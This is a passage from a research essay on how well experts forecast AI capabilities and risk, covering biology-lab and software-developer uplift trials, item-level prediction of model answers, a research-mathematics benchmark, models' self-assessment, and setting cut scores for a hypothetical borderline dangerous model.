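The virologists made the worst forecasts of the actual percentages. But they expected the smallest relative gain from AI, a ratio of 1.3, which is almost exactly the model's central estimate. Their main mistake was overestimating beginners. They thought nearly a third would succeed without AI, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. The trial's designers made a similar mistake after consulting experts and running pilots. They also expected one task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

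The differences between the groups are uncertain. Virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40% and everyone else's was 20%, a gap that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.065). The gap between superforecasters and the two groups of experts has a p-value of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which is only suggestive.

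The list of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ranked on 12 questions about the trial, is somewhat stronger evidence. It has ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups were equally accurate, the chance of a list with no virologists would be only about 1.5%. But all 12 questions are about the same trial, so anyone who happened to be pessimistic about beginners would have done well on most of them.

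Some of the optimism may be unrelated to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects found in social science experiments. Researchers usually have a reason to think the intervention they are testing works, and forecasters hear that reason before they see the data.

### How the result changed estimates of the danger

Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked them again about the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate forecasters.

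The median estimate of the risk fell by a third, which is a small change given what the same people said about hypothetical trials. Their median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% of the AI group did. On that scale, someone who had expected about 27% and then learned that the answer was 5% should have more than halved their estimate. In the earlier survey, described in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts had put the risk as high as 1.5% based on a test score, which is much less direct evidence than a trial in which half the beginners succeed.

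The forecasters now expect slow progress. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7% if Active Site repeats the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range for a trial in which one extra finisher changes the result by 1.3 points. They may have read too much into one flat result, just as they read too much into one large jump on FrontierMath.

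### Software developers

METR found the same optimism about software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. Most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from early 2025.

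The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. The researchers also gave details of the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them small payments for accurate predictions. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the study, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

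The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecast times correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and still did after doing the work. The outside experts' error was somewhat understandable, because earlier trials had found that AI saved 21% and 56% of the time on artificial programming tasks, and the experts' forecasts lie almost exactly midway between those figures.

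The size of the slowdown depends on how it is calculated. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and reproduces the 19%, but another reasonable summary of the same tasks is that the developers spent 24% more hours when using AI. METR's 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower. With only 16 developers, a more cautious method gives an interval that just includes zero. It is therefore debatable whether AI slowed these developers down at all, but even the more cautious interval excludes the 24% saving they expected.

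In August 2025, METR began a second experiment, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the ten developers who returned from the first study were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR considers both estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. All this probably removed the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR now thinks developers are likely to be faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but it can't say by how much.

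The developers' original forecast of 24% falls inside the newer interval for the returning group, so they may just have been a year early. This would resemble the missed forecast on MATH, which was badly wrong about the score but only slightly wrong about the date, though in that case forecasters expected progress too late.

Developers may also have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second experiment, estimates that AI sped up work by 6% across all tasks and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, though even 12% is a small speed-up.

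Others think the true gains are now very large. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses standard economic models and Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though he says others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which the first METR trial gives some reason to doubt. In that trial, tasks done with AI contained 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, yet took longer than tasks done without it.

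### Do people always expect too much?

Most of the other evidence agrees with the two trials. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a review by Lobentanzer (2026), covers programming and medicine. In one study of 252 doctors using AI to write up their notes, 86.5% felt that it saved them time, but the doctors' impressions had no overall relationship to the time it actually saved. Microsoft's advertising, which should not be scored as a forecast, claimed that its note-writing tool saved five minutes per appointment. A trial with 238 doctors found no significant saving from it, partly because they used it in only about a third of visits. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that ordinary people also overestimate how much AI helps them on simple tasks.

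The main exception is an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Lobentanzer reports that programmers finished a short, self-contained exercise 56% faster with it but estimated their gain at about 35%. Everyone did the same exercise, and the less experienced programmers gained the most.

In software, the estimates of how much AI helps all lie between about 20% and 39%, while the measured effects run from a 19% loss to a 56% gain. People seem to apply the same rough estimate to every kind of work, much as the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys may have given a number of years that felt right. If so, whether they guess too high or too low depends mainly on the work being measured. They would overestimate the help in a mature codebase and underestimate it on a well-defined exercise, which is the kind of task that most resembles a test.

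### Why a high test score need not help anyone

Active Site chose the models partly for their high scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares doing well on such tests to memorising a driver's manual, which is a poor guide to how someone drives.

Part of the gap arises because experts write the test questions, so each one already contains the relevant details in the right vocabulary. A beginner doing real work has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which facts are relevant and describe them. Zhang and colleagues found a gap even on tasks done entirely on a screen. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, but they often did worse than the models working alone, so some of the models' ability was lost when novices used them.

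A beginner also can't easily tell when an answer is wrong. According to Hong and colleagues, this may be why AI has helped trained scientists in other studies more than it helped these participants. Some skills may be easier to pick up by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Like the people without AI, the forecasters were judging its help without having used it in the study.

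Long jobs add another difficulty, because gains at most stages can be lost at the last one. In an invented example, beginners get through the three stages of a job 60%, 50% and 20% of the time, so 6% finish. AI raises the first two rates to 75% and 60%, but its mistakes lower the third to 15%. About 7% now finish, though a test of only the first two stages would show a clear benefit.

There is evidence of such mistakes. In Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. One core task included a planning step that needed only a computer, where AI ought to have been most useful. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who got that far as passing it. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and the models had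 often given wrong advice. Twelve people went on to complete the task. That is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the hands-on part may have been less of an obstacle than it looked. (The people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands, so 41% is probably generous.)

Finally, uplift measures how much better people do with AI than without it, which a test score doesn't show. A model can score well and still add little if the person already knew the material or could have found it online. The developers in METR's study had spent five years with their code and were already quick. Becker and colleagues found that they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Much of the time they saved on writing code went into checking it.

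### Small trials, old models and unpractised users

AI may help more than Hong and colleagues' trial suggests. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and participants got newer ones only in the last few weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hurt participants most, and that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written requests. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed that task instead of 12. This is a rough upper limit for one task, but it makes the forecasters' 7% for a 2026 repeat look low.

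The argument that users lacked practice is harder to assess. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that a trial measures a model and its user together, and that people may need months to learn what a model can do or to build tools around it. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment might have helped the models spot problems. But on the task that the researchers could analyse, heavier users of AI did no better than light users. The METR developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and no developer clearly improved in their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Practice may matter, but neither trial gives much evidence that it does.

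The Active Site trial could also overstate what beginners would manage in real life. The organisers simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and all the materials, which a person working alone would have to arrange first.

This evidence comes from only two trials with registered forecasts, both of which tested models from the first half of 2025 or soon after. More trials exist. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people of varying skill attempted hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The METR post argues for running trials like Active Site's about twice a year and for registering predictions first, which its author found very useful. Forecasts registered before the next few trials should show whether forecasters generally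 expect too much help from AI or, in 2025, just expected it too soon. For now, a panel of experts could easily underestimate a model's test score while overestimating the danger it poses.

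## Predicting which individual questions a model will answer correctly

A panel that underestimates a model's test score may have underestimated the model's general ability, which lowers its estimate for every question, or misjudged which questions are hard for the model. Predictions of individual answers can distinguish these mistakes, unlike forecasts of benchmark scores.

### Getting the average right and getting the order right

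Suppose a model takes a five-question test and gets A, B and C right and D and E wrong. Before the test, three judges estimated the chance that the model would answer each question correctly.

| Question | Model's answer | Olga | Paul | Rita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | Right | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| C | Right | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| E | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
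| Total | 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Olga predicted the total exactly but gave every question the same probability. Paul ranked the questions correctly but expected the model to get only half as many right as it did. Although their Brier scores are almost the same, Paul's mistake is much easier to correct. If the organisers add 0.3 to each of his probabilities, his total becomes correct and his Brier score improves to 0.14, while adding the same amount to each of Olga's probabilities would not improve her forecast.

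The order can matter even though a cut score depends only on the total. If the organisers later drop A and B as faulty, the model has one right answer out of the remaining three. Olga's total was accurate for the full set of questions, but her estimates now add up to 1.8, compared with 0.6 for Paul's and 1.3 for Rita's.

Researchers often measure the ordering skill with a number called AUROC. It is the probability that the judge gave a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. Random estimates score about 0.5 and a perfect order scores 1, whatever the average estimate is. Paul and Rita both score 1, and Olga scores 0.5 because ties count as half.

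Even a perfect judge would mispredict some attempts, because a model can answer a question correctly once and fail the next time. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, on 100 research-level mathematics questions, with 20 attempts at each. The model solved 27 questions every time, 25 never, and the other 48 only some of the time. Someone who knew the model's true chance on every question would still have an average Brier score of about 0.08 on a single attempt, while someone who gave every question the model's average of 52% would score 0.25. Knowing which questions are harder for the model can therefore improve predictions a lot, but a judge's score on a single attempt at each question partly reflects luck.

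### How laypeople predict a model's answers

In August 2023 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, an online game with 28 questions, ranging from the capital of France to a Wordle puzzle and a drawing of the US flag. For each question, players estimate the chance that the original release of GPT-4 answers correctly.

A player who leaves every answer at 50% gets a log loss of 0.69. On the results page that Carlini shows at the end, other players' average loss is worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions. The two exceptions are the capital of France (0.12) and a calculus problem (0.56). The average over all the questions is 1.40, about twice the loss from leaving every answer at 50%.

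Despite this poor average, the players may have known a fair amount about which questions GPT-4 could answer and been much too sure of their predictions. Log loss severely penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. The largest loss in the game seems to be 6.9, for giving the correct outcome a probability of one in a thousand. A player who was certain about every question and right about 80% of them would therefore also average roughly 1.4. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes the players as only marginally better than random guessing. That can't be true of their log loss, but it may be true of how often they gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%.

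The game probably understates how well people could predict a model's results on an ordinary exam. Carlini was interested in surprises and invites players to send him questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses. People with sensible general expectations will do badly on questions chosen because they are surprising. The players were also self-selected, and the results page doesn't separate those who work with AI from those who don't.

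Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use a model's performance on one question to predict its performance on another. Participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had done on a different question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks meant to be difficult for language models. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

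For most random pairs of questions, seeing whether a model answered one correctly didn't change people's estimate of whether it would answer the other correctly. This is often sensible, since a right answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Wrong answers changed estimates more often than right ones. When people did generalise, they were sometimes wrong. For example, Meta's Llama 2 correctly tracked the players' positions in a puzzle about a football match, and people who saw this became more confident about a second puzzle with almost the same wording, which Llama 2 got wrong.

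Vafa and colleagues then trained a small language model to imitate the participants and used it to compare eight AI models. They imagined a user who relies on a model only when it seems likely enough to be right. Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when the user needed a 50% chance of a right answer, but worst when the user needed 99%. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

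The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99% setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best of the eight models scored 0.392, a gap that could easily be chance with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The more useful finding is that people gave every model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The score at the 99% setting is almost entirely the chance of failure that people gave to those questions, and all eight scores are about 0.38 to 0.39. Part of people's error is unavoidable, because they didn't know which model they were judging.

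### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such mistakes because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for AI, an assumption the paper calls human projection. To test this, they used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and the average person solved 67%. The problems that ChatGPT got wrong were no harder for people, on average, than the ones it got right.

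The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For each additional percentage point of people who fail a problem, the first group lowered its estimate by about 0.65 points and the second by about 0.32. The second group's estimate was therefore about 19 points lower for a problem that 80% of people fail than for one that 20% fail, although ChatGPT did about equally well on both.

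The participants gave a problem's difficulty for humans only half as much weight when judging ChatGPT as when judging a person, so they had some idea that AI is different. But they still gave it too much weight. They also treated a failure on an easy problem as strong evidence that ChatGPT was weak, which would be a reasonable inference about a person.

Angoff judges whose estimates bunch towards the middle are too optimistic about hard questions and too pessimistic about easy ones. Someone who wrongly assumes that a model finds the same questions hard as humans do will make the opposite mistake. A judge could make both mistakes at once, and nobody can say in advance which would be larger.

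Even with feedback, many people did not learn when to use an AI. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 problems to either a person or an AI. The problems were of two kinds, in equal numbers. People succeeded 78% of the time on the first kind and 23% of the time on the second, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The best policy was to use people for the first kind and the AI for the second. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up choosing this policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box".

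Some of these failures weren't really errors of judgement. Participants saw the result only for the person or AI they had picked, and someone who tried each 15 times on the first kind of problem would have had to detect a 12-point difference with a standard error of about 16 points. Using the AI for everything also led to only about one extra wrong answer in 20 problems. But neither point explains why the black box helped, so projection probably played a part. With fewer than 60 people in each group, it's uncertain how large that part was.

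*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A panel member who thinks this way and hears that a model is excellent at mathematics would raise their estimates for every question on a biology test by too much.

These experiments tested laypeople's predictions about models from 2023 or earlier. A virologist who uses current models every day might predict much better. She might also make a more specialised version of the same error, by assuming that questions hard for virologists are hard for models.

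### How well human difficulty predicts AI success

Projecting human difficulty onto AI is only a mistake if the two differ, and how much they differ depends on the test. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open-source BLOOM. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming cities, answering science questions and rearranging information. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people whom survey participants expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and unscrambling a jumble of 16 letters scored 97.

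Questions that people found harder were also harder for the models, with high correlations in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. But no LLaMA model answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it was nearly error-free only on science questions of up to medium difficulty. Models trained to follow instructions were more accurate than raw models, but their errors matched human difficulty less closely. If this pattern has continued, human difficulty has become a worse guide to model errors as models have improved.

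Zhou and colleagues found high correlations and Dreyfuss and Raux found none, probably because Zhou's items covered a much wider range. They ran from sums a child could do to additions of 100-digit numbers, and almost any test taker will do worse on the latter. School mathematics problems are much more alike. Zhou's ratings also came mostly from people with no special expertise, who find nearly all graduate-level science questions close to impossible. On that scale, a panel's whole test might be rated between 95 and 100, where the ratings don't show which question is harder.

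Exam results from trained people give a better idea of what specialists could achieve. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compares the share of medical students who got each question wrong with how difficult the question was for AI models. The rank correlation was 0.32 for the first exam and 0.33 for the second, with over 3,200 questions in each. If difficulty follows a roughly bell-shaped curve for both students and models, the question in a random pair that is harder for students is also harder for models about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

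These figures use the students' actual results, which a judge would not have. A medical teacher who knew exactly how hard each question was for students, and nothing else, would do only slightly better than chance at ranking the questions by difficulty for a model. Knowing what models are good at could improve the ranking. The correlation may also understate the true relationship, because if strong models miss few questions, which ones they miss depends partly on luck.

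Human solving time is another possible guide, and METR's time horizons depend on it. METR's two estimates for Mythos imply that tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing are at least five times as long as those it has an 80% chance of completing. If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the length doubles, one doubling lowers a 50% chance to about 36% at worst. So knowing that one task takes an expert twice as long as another should change a judge's estimate only modestly.

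Human solving time is also an unreliable way to compare different kinds of task. If the Redwood researcher's estimate is right, and horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results, a two-day task of that kind can be easier for a model than a half-day task of another. FrontierMath's difficulty levels have the same weakness because they also describe difficulty for people. Human difficulty and solving time seem to work best for comparing questions of a single type, so a panel could use them with more confidence on a hundred similar multiple-choice questions than on a test that mixes image questions, calculations and long written answers.

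### Writing questions that models fail

Specialists who submit a question to a benchmark are often making a rough prediction that models can't answer it, because that is the kind of question the organisers want. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that leading models failed, logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 of these stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. Roughly four in five didn't, although the organisers offered prizes for the best questions.

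This doesn't mean that experts were wrong about AI 80% of the time. There was no penalty for trying a question, so some people must have submitted one out of curiosity, or changed a few words and tried again. The organisers also accepted submissions from anyone with a suitable question, so not every author was a leading specialist. Still, writers who could reliably identify questions that the models of 2024 couldn't answer would not have needed so many attempts.

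The Leipzig project was a smaller and more careful version of the same exercise. Between April 1st and May 15th, 2026, 49 research mathematicians wrote 100 questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. Each question needed a single, hard-to-guess answer and a solution that did not depend on unpublished work. Five leading models attempted each draft, and the author could proceed only if at most three of them got it right. Authors saw the models' replies, and many then revised their questions, even ones that had already passed.

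Stump and colleagues then tested the finished set in four stages.

| Stage (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Questions solved by the best model | Questions no model had yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13th | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| May 22nd | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2nd | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28th | 9 (two of them more powerful modes of other models) | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The question writers' best successes were the 41 questions that no model answered correctly in mid-May. Within three weeks, existing models had solved 39 of them, 25 through repeated attempts and another 14 with slower, more expensive versions. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercise-style questions based on public research have reached their limits as a test of the best models.

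The September results are harder to interpret because the models could now use web search and code execution, and the questions had been public since June, before any of the September models came out. Stump and colleagues expect future models to improve on this set for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

A single failure is also poor evidence that a question is hard for a model. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved 13 of the 100 questions on its single attempt in May. Given 20 attempts at each, it solved 44 at least once, although only 15% of its attempts succeeded. Four questions went unsolved by every model in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May with 20 attempts each.

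Filtering a benchmark to keep only questions that models failed makes this worse. If five models each have a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, there is a 17% chance that all five fail and the question looks impossible. Given 20 more attempts, one of those models would almost certainly answer it correctly at least once. A panel rating questions from a filtered benchmark might conclude that the chance of a correct answer is near zero because the best models failed every question, but for many of the questions the true chance could be 20% or 30%.

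The mathematicians weren't asked to state probabilities, so the project can't show how well calibrated they were or whether they could have ranked their own questions by difficulty. They also had to stay within published work, which frustrated many who would have preferred to write about their current research. Deep knowledge of the subject and watching five models attempt each draft were not enough for them to find weaknesses that lasted a month. Experts in other fields may find this easier. The virologists who wrote SecureBio's test, for example, drew on lab experience that is rarely published.

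The question writers sometimes got their own answers wrong. After the workshop, an AI review flagged possible mathematical problems in 16 questions. The writers revised 12 and the organisers removed 3. During later testing, the writers corrected four more answers, three of which then matched what GPT-5.5 Pro had already given. If a judge had given the model a low chance on one of those three questions, the judge would have seemed right under the original answer key, even though the model had answered correctly.

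Test conditions can matter more than the difference between two questions. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved 68 of the 100 questions with web search alone, and it often used up its budget on repeated searches without giving an answer. It solved 90 when it could also run code and had a higher effort setting. The difference is 1.4 in log-odds, which is larger than the gap between a predicted 30% and an actual 60%.

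In the spring, running code had instead made models do worse overall on research mathematics. They tried to compute everything by brute force and ran out of time, so the organisers switched code execution off. An expert who learned this in April and still relied on it in September would have been wrong.

### Predicting one model from another

The easiest way to predict whether a model can answer a question is to see whether a similar model already has. The Leipzig results show that in September GPT-6 Astra solved 87 (96%) of the 91 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had solved, but only 4 of the 9 that Sol Pro had missed. For two models from the same company, one model's result on a question is very informative about the other's.

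A weaker model's successes help predict which questions a stronger model will solve, but its failures don't. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 41 questions and missed 59. Astra solved 40 of the 41 and 51 of the 59. The connection was much looser in a similar June comparison between rival companies' strongest models. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 93% of the questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think had solved and 82% of those it hadn't. Deep Think gave no answer to some of the questions it failed, which weakens the comparison, but two strong models can clearly fail on quite different questions.

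Researchers have also trained programs to make these predictions. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such a program an *assessor*. It reads a question and estimates the chance that a particular model will answer correctly, without seeing the answer. To compare assessors, *PredictaBoard* supplies question-by-question results for 38 open models and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Assessors are trained on some of the questions and tested on others. They are also tested on BIG-Bench Hard, to see whether their predictions stay accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

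The main *PredictaBoard* score is the share of questions left after a user throws out those with the lowest estimates until the model's error rate on the rest falls below a limit, such as 5%. In the five-question example, Paul and Rita would each keep A, B and C, with no errors, and get the same score. Olga gave every question the same number, so she would have to keep all five, with a 40% error rate, or none.

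This measure makes sense for a user who wants to know when to trust a model, but it is wrong for a panel setting a cut score, because it measures only whether the questions are ranked in the right order, not whether the average is right. Paul would do as well as Rita even though his total was half what it should have been. *PredictaBoard* also includes the Brier score and a variant devised by the statistician Robert Winkler, which gives zero to anyone who, like Olga, predicts the model's average success rate for every question.

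According to Pacchiardi and colleagues' review of earlier research, assessors can be quite accurate on familiar kinds of question. In one study, language models trained to predict whether they could answer a question did so satisfactorily, except on new kinds of task. In another, using small models to predict the results of larger ones almost halved both errors and computation on some tasks. Item response theory can also predict results, but only on questions that other models have already attempted. A panel's questions may be new, and organisers may not want to show dangerous ones to many models to collect the data.

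### Asking the model itself

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chance of completing each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't.

Models tend to overestimate their own performance, whereas forecasters have mostly underestimated benchmark results. Averaging the two won't necessarily cancel the errors, because they may differ in size. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ordering tasks by how likely they were to succeed. Claude models were the exception, improving from one version to the next at both ordering the tasks and estimating their overall performance.

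Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience corrects the overestimates. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that learned from its results should have lowered its average estimate of its chance of success to about 50%. None lowered it that far, although several became less confident. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 began to turn down more contracts and made more money, even though they became only slightly better at identifying the ones they could complete.

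On longer tasks, experience sometimes made the estimates worse. The researchers gave ten models problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were clearly better at the end than at the start at telling which problems they would solve. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than those that don't, which surprised the researchers.

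Barkan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cash and others in which language models predicted their own results on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people predicted theirs, or better.

How well models predict their own accuracy also depends on how they are asked. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested models on predicting facts about individual cases in a dataset, with no examples to learn from. The models gave comparatively unreliable ratings of their own skill when the researchers described a whole task to them. Their probabilities for individual cases were badly calibrated but still useful, because the models were more accurate on cases where they gave more extreme probabilities.

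The same study found that a model could do well on one task and badly on another from the same dataset, and that its broad expertise in a subject didn't explain the difference. Knowing that a model is good at virology may therefore help a panel predict its average score on a virology test, but it gives little help in predicting which questions the model will miss.

Assessors need past results from an existing model, and models' own estimates require an existing model that can answer questions about itself. Both can give a panel useful evidence about the strongest models available today, but a borderline dangerous model has no past results and can't be asked.

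## What the record implies for the item probabilities of a borderline dangerous model

The record of predictions about real models seems to suggest a simple correction for a panel's estimates. The argument runs as follows.

1. Experts tend to underestimate how well AI will do on written tests.
2. Experts who underestimate real models will also underestimate a borderline dangerous model.
3. If the judges' item probabilities are too low, the cut score is too low.
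4. So the panel's cut score will be too low, and evaluators will treat harmless models as dangerous.

Experts have mostly underestimated AI on written tests, though some forecasts since late 2024 were too high. It is doubtful whether this record applies to judges' item probabilities for a borderline dangerous model, which are added to get the cut score, because the forecasters were predicting how real models would perform and the judges are considering a hypothetical one.

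### Three ways to be wrong

A judge estimating an item probability assumes that the model is just capable enough to be dangerous, whenever such a model might exist. Unlike a score forecast, the estimate is not tied to a date.

In the simplest form of item response theory, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. So a judge could be wrong by a decade about when a dangerous model will arrive and still get every item probability right.

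| Error | What the judge gets wrong | When it carries over to an Angoff panel | Effect on the cut score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When AI will reach a given level | Only if judges picture the borderline model by reference to today's models or to a date | Moves every item the same way |
| Linking | How well a model must do on the test to be dangerous | Always | Moves every item the same way |
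| Ranking | Which questions are harder for the model than others | If the borderline model finds the same questions hard as the models researchers have studied | Mostly cancels in the total |

Date forecasts can be wrong only about timing, and many errors in score forecasts are partly about timing too. Most of the famous misses are therefore evidence about timing errors, which matter least to a panel. The best evidence about linking comes from predictions of uplift, and the best evidence about ranking from predictions of individual answers.

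### When a timing error reaches the cut score

Suppose the best model today scores 30% on a test, and a judge thinks AI will become dangerous in two years. She expects scores to rise by 0.5 in log-odds each year, so she pictures a borderline dangerous model that scores 54% and sets her cut score there. In fact, scores rise by 1 in log-odds each year, and the best model in two years will score 76%. If AI does become dangerous in two years, her cut score is 22 points too low.

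Whether a model is dangerous presumably depends on what it can do, not on when it is built. If a model becomes dangerous once it is 1 higher in log-odds than today's best, faster progress only means that this happens in one year instead of two. The dangerous model still scores 54%, so the judge's cut score was right even though her date was wrong.

The item probabilities therefore depend on how judges picture the borderline model. Zieky and Perie argue that judges always rely on what they think candidates can do, even when asked what candidates should be able to do. For example, nobody would require a three-minute mile for proficiency in physical education, because no student can run one. A panel on AI danger will probably rely on its impressions of existing models in the same way, which can make its estimates too high or too low.

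A judge with an outdated impression may think the best models score 30% when they already score 50%. If she correctly believes that these models are harmless and that a dangerous one would be slightly better, she might set the cut at 40%, which harmless models already exceed. The biologists who took SecureBio's virology test but never used AI in their work would be prone to this mistake.

A judge who knows the current scores can make the opposite mistake by assuming that today's models must be harmless because nothing terrible has happened. She will then put the borderline above the highest current score, however high that is. A panel that met every year and reasoned this way would keep raising the cut score, and no model would stay above it for long.

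### Linking a score to danger

Judges can avoid timing errors by ignoring dates, but they can't avoid the linking problem, because to picture a borderline dangerous model they have to decide how much a model must know to be dangerous. Judges find this kind of task difficult even in schools. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to estimate how their own sixth-grade students would do on a 50-question science test. Their estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for the borderline students, but not very accurate for either. A paper on medical exams, *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, notes that assessors may have very different ideas of what a borderline candidate is. Those assessors have at least met some candidates, but nobody on an AI panel has encountered a borderline dangerous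 model.

A small workshop shows how much experts can disagree about AI. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours, depending on the task. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve that task but nothing harder, and estimated the chance that a criminal group using it would create malware for an attack on a large company. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%.

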